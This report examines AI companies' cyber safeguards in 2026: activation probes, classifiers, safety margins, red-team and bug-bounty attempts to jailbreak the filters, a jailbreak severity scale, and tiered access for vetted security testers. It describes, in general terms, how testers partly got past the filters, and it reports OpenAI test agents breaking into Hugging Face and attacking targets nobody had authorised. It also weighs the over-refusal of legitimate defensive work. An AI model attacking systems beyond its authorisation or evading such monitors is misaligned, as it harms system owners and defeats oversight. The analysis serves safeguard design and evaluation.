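Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model sold in two settings, and Anthropic relies on filters to block the more dangerous hacking tasks in the public setting. Both settings cost the same, which in June was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Prices have been a fifth lower since November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

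Such a filter can let an attacker through or block a programmer who meant no harm. Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other.

### From request to answer

If a customer asks Fable to find a way into a company's web server, the model itself may decline, because Anthropic trains it to turn down dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this training as one of several defences that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse.

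Another program checks the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes. Anthropic calls this program a probe in the system card for Fable 5, the technical report it published with the model. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here the h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. If s is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the exchange. The model already computes the activations, so the check adds little computation, and Anthropic runs it on all traffic. A probe can also catch a request that a list of forbidden words would miss, because the same question in different wording often produces similar activations.

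The probe sends flagged exchanges to a classifier, a separate language model that examines them more closely. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block or allow the exchange. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works through many steps, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

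Long tasks are also harder to judge, since the opening steps may look innocent. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside companies that tested the filters, found that they reacted both to risky words and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of it had appeared.

The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers using the API get a refusal unless they have switched it on, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The notice that the model has changed can be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had answered. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that users thought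 Fable had become dumber when it returned to sale in July. An outside benchmarking firm then showed that the filters were passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Users who fall back to Opus 4.8 still get a capable model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* notes that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source projects from a short description. Opus 4.8's own filters cut that to 1%. Anthropic therefore claims only that Fable gives no more help with hacking than a model already on sale. That claim also depends on how well Anthropic guards the fallback model. paddo points out that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

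Anthropic can also look for misuse after the model has answered. It keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' cloud services, to spot attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It has promised not to train models on these records, to log every time a person looks at them, and to delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases. Despite these promises, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions.

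### How OpenAI's filters differ

OpenAI also combines trained refusals and classifiers with later searches for abuse. With GPT‑5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. For GPT‑6 Astra, it strengthened the model's refusals and made the safeguards better at taking account of a user's requests in other conversations.

The rules are also stricter for some accounts. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of its requests, and OpenAI monitors it using more context. Two customers can ask Astra the same question and get different answers. This approach uses evidence that a single request doesn't contain, such as a history of suspicious questions. It also concentrates the harm from mistakes on particular users, because the model will repeatedly refuse a penetration tester whom OpenAI wrongly considers risky.

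Another set of classifiers monitors Astra for actions the user did not authorise. They check the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API simply stops. OpenAI warned before the launch that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. It expected more friction at first than it ultimately wants.

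### The safety margin

Requests to Fable range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. If Anthropic set the filter to start blocking exactly where harm begins, it would miss any harmful request that looked slightly more innocent than it was. Anthropic therefore knowingly blocks a band of requests just below that point that are probably fine, called the safety margin. For a simple probe, widening this margin means lowering the threshold for s.

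The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets answers to requests inside the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones just beyond it, since these answers are unlikely to do much harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours, because an attacker could use the same one at every stage of an operation.

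Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic knew this would annoy users but accepted it so it could release the model's other abilities quickly. It made a similar tradeoff after the June suspension, when it retrained the classifier to block the technique at issue in over 99% of cases. The retraining also caused the classifier to flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

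### A million invented sessions

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless sessions than malicious ones. Suppose Fable handles a million sessions, 1,000 of them malicious, and its filter catches 99% of the malicious sessions but also blocks 2% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks 990 malicious sessions and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the sessions it blocks are harmless.

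In general, the share of blocks that hit harmless users is

f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + cm),

where m is the share of sessions that are malicious, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it blocks. With so few malicious sessions, even a small f produces more blocks than all the attackers put together.

The next table shows what happens if Anthropic widens the margin or improves the classifier to misjudge fewer harmless users. All the figures are invented.

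| Filter | Malicious sessions missed | Harmless sessions blocked | Share of blocks that hit harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 10 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Wider margin: catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 1 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Better classifier: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.3% | 10 | 2,997 | 75% |

The wider margin stops nine more malicious sessions and blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each extra malicious session stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If Opus 4.8 answers a blocked harmless user instead, that user may just get slightly worse code. A missed malicious session could lead to a break-in at a hospital, or it could come from a beginner who gets nowhere.

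The calculation treats each session separately, but a determined attacker will try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block. But an account with dozens of blocked requests is easy to notice, so the later review of accounts matters even when the filter is good.

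### Measured costs

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct blocks, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. The figure also covers filters unrelated to hacking, such as those for biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model.

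An average over all sessions hides how much the burden varies with the work. Outside testers who ran Fable 5 on standard benchmarks before the June suspension found much higher rates in some fields, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports:

| Test | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
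| Agents' Last Exam, made up of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, so these rates reflect the biology filter at least as much as the cyber filter.

Much of the filters' effect on a model's usefulness depends on whether another model answers the blocked questions. When Vals AI tested Fable on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable's filters blocked. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, so the filters must have blocked well over a third of the questions. A customer using the app would hardly have noticed, but a developer who hadn't turned on fallback to another model would have received no answer to those questions.

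Falling back to a weaker model works less well on long, difficult jobs. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

The cyber filter also affects programming unrelated to security. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards. paddo notes that the tasks had no cyber content. Because the two models are otherwise identical, this is unusually clean evidence of the filters' effect on performance, although only on one benchmark. Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid, because a programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a vulnerability read code in much the same way.

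Security workers are probably the worst affected, and several complained within days of the launch. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes the head of an IBM research team, who found that Fable refused even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

### Fewer blocks since the summer

Anthropic has reduced the number of blocks since then, partly by letting users of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. For Opus 5, this was the only change from Fable 5's cyber rules. Anthropic expected Opus 5's filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek. Penetration testing and exploit writing remained blocked.

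On both models, Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which contain the machine instructions a computer runs rather than the code programmers wrote. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they look after, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. For example, a researcher checking a commercial product for flaws may not have its source code.

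To measure false alarms on Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. This test is more useful than counting blocks across all sessions because it excludes the attackers Anthropic meant to stop. However, it relies on the language model to recognise defenders, which is close to the problem the filter is supposed to solve.

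Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% reduction can't be combined with the 85% for Opus 5, because they have different starting points and Anthropic gave the 85% as an expectation. Anthropic has also narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, so it triggers on far fewer harmless requests.

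Blocking fewer requests is an improvement only if the filters still catch attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible result on Anthropic's set of harmful examples. That is reassuring about ordinary misuse, but the test can't distinguish between filters that both get that result. Finding the remaining weaknesses takes people who are actively trying to get past the filters.

### How hard are the filters to get past?

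Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The testers behind the 1,000-hour estimate were attacking Opus 4.8, which had filters very similar to Fable 5's, although the announcement made it sound as if all the testing had been on Fable 5 itself. The testers made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only for a specific, fairly simple task. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 had drawn 2,000 submissions by early June, none of them successful.

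These conditions made the filters harder to bypass than they would be in a real attack. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back, and allowed it up to 400 turns per task. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% result for Fable 5 a significant weakness.

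Experts with more freedom made some progress. Within hours, the UK's AI Security Institute got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. The institute was still testing when Fable went on sale, and warned against treating the time it had needed as a measure of the filters' strength. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, got a working Firefox exploit from Opus 4.8 protected by Fable's filters, after spending five days adapting a method it had developed against an earlier version.

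Anthropic had aimed for filters that would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so these results are roughly what it expected. Needing a few days of expert work would deter a lone opportunist but not an intelligence service. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", valuable for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop those with time and money. Slowing attackers still helps if Anthropic can notice the attempts and update the filters before an attacker can exploit a successful one.

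The newer tests of Fable 5.1 were more favourable to Anthropic. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent more than 6,500 requests, but could not get a complete working exploit from Fable alone. The testers did get one in four sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help. If so, Fable added little, but the sessions also show that a filter on one company's model can check only the part of an attacker's work that goes through that model.

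Two other companies tested Fable 5.1 before its release. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker, trained on real jailbreak attempts, to ask 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on only two of the dual-use questions. Anthropic's own automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. That was a reasonably good result, because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5 and its filters blocked fewer defenders.

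GPT‑6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. These results are mainly evidence about training, and OpenAI's separate classifiers should stop some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse can't be compared with the 5% of tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker completed, because OpenAI counted individual requests, while Anthropic let its attacker keep trying for hundreds of turns and checked whether it had achieved the goal.

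### Rating a jailbreak

People disagree about whether a model's output counts as a serious failure, even when everyone can see it. Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Jailbreaks had no equivalent of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which is widely used to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. In the summer, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners.

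The scale rates a jailbreak on four measures. Anthropic uses two to describe what an attacker gains and two to describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble.

| Measure | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can already do the same | Expert-level output that could do severe harm |
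| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

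Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease if it could give an experienced hacker a superb exploit but worked only for someone who was also very good at prompting language models.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A zero for capability gain overrides the other three scores, so a widely known prompt that works every time would still rate as informational if it only produced a scan that free tools already provide.

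Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak exposed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the method was unreliable and worked on nothing else. They might also raise it if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

The level also depends on the date of the assessment. In the Log4Shell example, the same output is rated severe in December 2021 and zero today, although nobody has repaired the filter. Discoverability can raise the level over time, since a technique scores zero on that measure while a trusted tester keeps it secret and the maximum once it is public.

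This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a single rating soon goes out of date. Raters can also disagree about what other models can do. Anthropic found that several weaker models could reproduce the results of the technique behind the June suspension, which would put the technique near the bottom of the scale. Someone who thought those models less capable would rate it higher. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard, and OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating. Until the companies agree on one, each developer decides how serious a failure of its own filters is.

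## Who gets the less restricted versions?

A filter that checks only the request will block a penetration tester with a signed contract as readily as a thief. Anthropic and OpenAI let such testers apply for a version with fewer blocks, but both companies changed the terms several times during 2026. In April, Anthropic's strongest model was available only to about fifty organisations that the company had chosen. By December, a freelance researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for that model's successor and might get an answer in two days. OpenAI admitted individuals from the start, but it now reserves the looser settings of its newest models for organisations.

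### From a list of partners to an application form

Anthropic named twelve participants when it launched Project Glasswing: itself, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. Choosing such organisations lets a small programme benefit many more people, because a fix in Windows or Linux also protects users outside the programme.

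The partners could use the model on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search for flaws in source code and compiled programs, and to run penetration tests. It meant its free credits to cover most of this work. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 in June. Partners would share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the reports.

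On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many were in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

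In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the two hundred members and too many to choose by hand. It already ran an application process, the Cyber Verification Program, for security workers whose work its public filters kept blocking. But that programme had a single level of access and covered Opus and Sonnet models, so Mythos was available only through Glasswing.

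Anthropic merged the two on 6 October by splitting the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and moving Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the highest. It did not make them qualify again for its current models. New applicants for that tier must show that they do high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough, so some of the original members might not get in if they applied today.

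OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February and later made it part of Daybreak. In August, OpenAI divided the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red because, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models to investigate it. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says Daybreak Blue fixes this problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. However, it mainly helps those who applied before an incident, because it is hard to start an application while responding to one.

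OpenAI was stricter than Anthropic with its existing members. Those approved under the old programme, even for the GPT‑5.5‑Cyber model, needed separate approval for Daybreak Red.

### The tiers in December 2026

The table combines the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for applicants. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Proof required | Seat limit | Models |
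|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity or business check; description of the work; basic login security | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Organisations | As above, plus evidence of real testing work, background checks and tighter security | 75 | Same as Defense Access |
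| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | As above, plus authority to test such systems and a list of the work that Red Team Access blocks | 25 | Same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Identity or organisation check; intended use; a hardware security key for individuals | None stated | Fewer refusals on GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna |
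| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security testing and vulnerability research | Businesses and other organisations | Separate approval, and another one for GPT‑6 Cyber | None stated | Blue's models, plus fewer refusals on GPT‑6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models; GPT‑5.6‑Cyber; GPT‑6 Cyber if approved |

The companies set the main boundary between tiers in about the same place. Users in the lower tiers can study attacks and repair the damage, but they need a higher tier for work that involves breaking into systems.

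Anthropic and OpenAI enforce their restrictions differently. All of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, but the tier determines how much cyber work those models will do. A company can therefore have access to Mythos 5.2 but be unable to use it for exploit development. In April, access to Mythos meant access to nearly everything it could do, but now a company's tier is a better guide to what it can use than the name of the model. OpenAI's tiers have different safeguards, and the top tier also has a different model.

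### What Anthropic asks for

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access. One of its administrators applies for the whole firm and gives its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also proves their own identity with a physical passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. The firm then describes what its testers do and how they would use Claude.

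So far this only establishes that the firm exists. To show that it really does security work, it needs one of four things in its own name:

- the authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- recent credit for a flaw in the catalogue
- a recognised testing accreditation

A firm with none of these can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services and employs at least two testers with recognised qualifications. It must also send a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with the confidential parts removed.

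Anthropic has different requirements for companies that test only their own systems. A bank, for example, would need to show proof of its security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It would also need to name its red team and the team's leader, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply qualifications, published work or a past test report. Government red teams can also apply, with somewhat less paperwork.

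Most of this evidence is hard for an anonymous criminal to fake, since Anthropic prefers public registers that it can check itself and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots. The credit for a recent flaw looks like the weakest item, because public models have made finding and reporting a vulnerability much easier, and a dishonest firm could do it once to get in. The firm would still have to pass the business check and meet the other conditions, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who has the right documents. A firm's past good conduct also doesn't guarantee that an employee won't later help attackers.

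The next set of requirements guards against stolen accounts, because checks on a tester's identity are useless if an attacker steals the tester's login. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it also requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and managed devices with protection against malware.

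Applicants declare that they have these controls. Anthropic's software can enforce some of the rules, for example by keeping access off until an organisation stops using API keys, but it cannot confirm that an employer ran a proper background check.

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although heavy demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Organisations that qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

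A genuine security company can still fail vetting. In October, Anthropic listed reasons such as the risk that somebody could pass the capability on, or that the law where the applicant operates could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or police organisations. These judgements are harder for an applicant to predict than decisions based on the lists of certificates.

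### What stays off limits

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, a rule that will mostly catch careless attackers. A tester with Specialized Access may try to break into a power company's control system with permission, but may not use Claude to damage the equipment.

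The list for the tiers is much shorter than the one for Fable 5, which also included hiding malware from antivirus software. The shorter list gives only examples, so it's unclear whether a red team may practise this. Red Team Access does cover adversary emulation, which means copying a real attacker's methods, and real attackers try to avoid detection. A team that needs this work would do well to ask before paying for a subscription.

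Anthropic warns that its classifiers will sometimes mistakenly block work that an approved user's tier allows. Approval also changes only the cyber safeguards, so a hospital researcher with Defense Access would still be subject to the biology filter.

OpenAI requires users to agree not to compromise a system without authorisation or go beyond what the authorisation allows, even with techniques that are legitimate elsewhere. They may test somebody else's system if its owner has explicitly agreed. OpenAI also says that neither Blue nor Red removes every safeguard.

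### What OpenAI asks for

Individuals apply to OpenAI directly, while an administrator must apply on an organisation's behalf. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills and the work it wants to do. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, so its applicants can judge better than OpenAI's what will be enough.

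OpenAI has also been less forgiving when its identity check goes wrong. In August, it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check, and its support staff could neither change nor explain the result. The company had also found a fault in its verification process and removed Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to apply again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

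A large contract doesn't guarantee approval either. Money is still a barrier for many defenders, since these models use a lot of tokens on a long search for flaws. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. That is ten times the credit Anthropic offered for Glasswing, although each company values its offer at its own prices. State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest in OpenAI's offer.

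Some maintainers get help without applying for a tier. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits search open-source software for flaws, check the results and write fixes. They have worked on 65 projects and found 1,885 issues. Maintainers have accepted 458 of the 661 resulting patches. The accepted patches equal 24% of the issues, twice the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had a known patch in November. The comparison is rough because the two companies count different things, but it makes sense that maintainers can move faster when someone else has written and tested the fix.

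### One flaw at three levels of access

In May, OpenAI published an example of how its access levels differed in practice. The levels were then the public GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. The example used a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw, which had been public since December 2025, let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server.

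The user first asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, with documentation. Defenders want such a demonstration so they can check that a repair has worked. The public model's filters blocked the request, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT‑5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit for it, tested both and wrote the instructions.

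Next the user asked the models to try the exploit on a live system by running one harmless command. GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber carried out the request and reported that it had broken into the test service.

The second request, as OpenAI published it, included no proof that the user had the owner's permission. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber went ahead because OpenAI had already checked the kind of customer who could use it. If OpenAI chooses the wrong customer, the mistake can therefore lead directly to an attack on somebody else.

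### What the completion test measures

In August, OpenAI measured the differences between its levels with its test of advanced requests, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The full results include the earlier GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

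Out of 1,000 such requests, Blue would complete five more than the public version, and Red would complete 930 more than Blue. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests the test included. If it included only a few hundred, the gap between the public version and Blue would be one or two answers and could easily be due to chance.

Blue removes the system-level filters around GPT‑5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses nearly all of these requests. OpenAI intends Blue for other work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Its announcement gives no figures for how often Blue completes those tasks or how much worse the public version does, which a hospital's security team would want to know.

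GPT‑5.5‑Cyber refused more than two in five requests on this test, and researchers who had already passed the checks complained that it kept refusing. This explains why OpenAI trained a new model. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that reads Chrome's stored cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied. A tester might use such a program to show what an intruder could take from a laptop, but a thief can use stolen cookies to get into the victim's online accounts. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards still blocked credential theft for Trusted Access users.

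Because the test measures willingness and not success, a model could score 100% by supplying exploits that fail. The results of OpenAI's skill tests were more mixed. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse on a test that included writing up vulnerabilities, apparently because some of its reports lacked detail. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits, within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber had won every test, but OpenAI's results contradict this.

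For some customers, having a model that will do the work may matter more than these differences. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said GPT‑5.6‑Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that quotation, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer. The first group to get the model also included large companies such as Accenture, IBM and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in both this group and the first Glasswing group, so some of the best-equipped defenders had early access to both AI companies' restricted models.

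### GPT‑6 Cyber and Astra

GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of GPT‑6 Astra with further training for authorised vulnerability research. Like Astra, it has OpenAI's Critical rating. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). OpenAI's researchers reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. They reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers, with suggested patches.

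The gain over Astra itself is less clear. Irregular, the outside security company that had tested Astra, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT‑6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in the challenge set.

OpenAI also trained GPT‑6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. To test this, it gave the model a difficult task and surrounded it with other services that were easy to break into. Without special instructions, GPT‑6 Cyber attacked an unauthorised target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. With the instructions that OpenAI uses for real customers, it never did. This is a large improvement, and such violations matter more in a model that is willing to attack.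 But OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face break-in, and a model trained with that incident in mind could still go wrong in a different way.

At launch, OpenAI offered GPT‑6 Cyber to a select group of customers in its Daybreak Red tier and planned to include the rest over the following weeks. At the end of November, Red customers still needed a separate approval and a check of their security setup to use the model. The previous model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, is now open to the whole Red tier, and operators of critical infrastructure have their own Red group.

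Anyone can buy Astra, but the public version has standard safeguards, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted at launch that its cyber capabilities were not equally open to everyone. In early November, Riley reported that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. By the end of the month, however, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only inside an organisation that also had Red. For GPT‑6.2 Astra, the customer must have Red and switch it on for the request.

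Individuals can't normally apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. A lone researcher with Blue therefore gets the same GPT‑6.2 Astra as the general public, and has to use GPT‑6 Sol or an older model to avoid some refusals. The same person could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model.

In April, commentators contrasted Anthropic's short list of partners with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals. For the newest models, the two companies' approaches have nearly reversed. It is harder to say which company lets the researcher do more, because Anthropic has published no completion rates for its tiers and Defense Access excludes exploit development.

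### Google and other developers

Google has concentrated on giving defenders a head start. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model with extra skill at finding and patching flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could join the pilot. They were to use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, which presumably gives them less freedom than direct access would.

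Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to advanced models for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also lists selected cloud customers and cybersecurity partners among those who get access. Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first when it launched the model in September, according to Riley.

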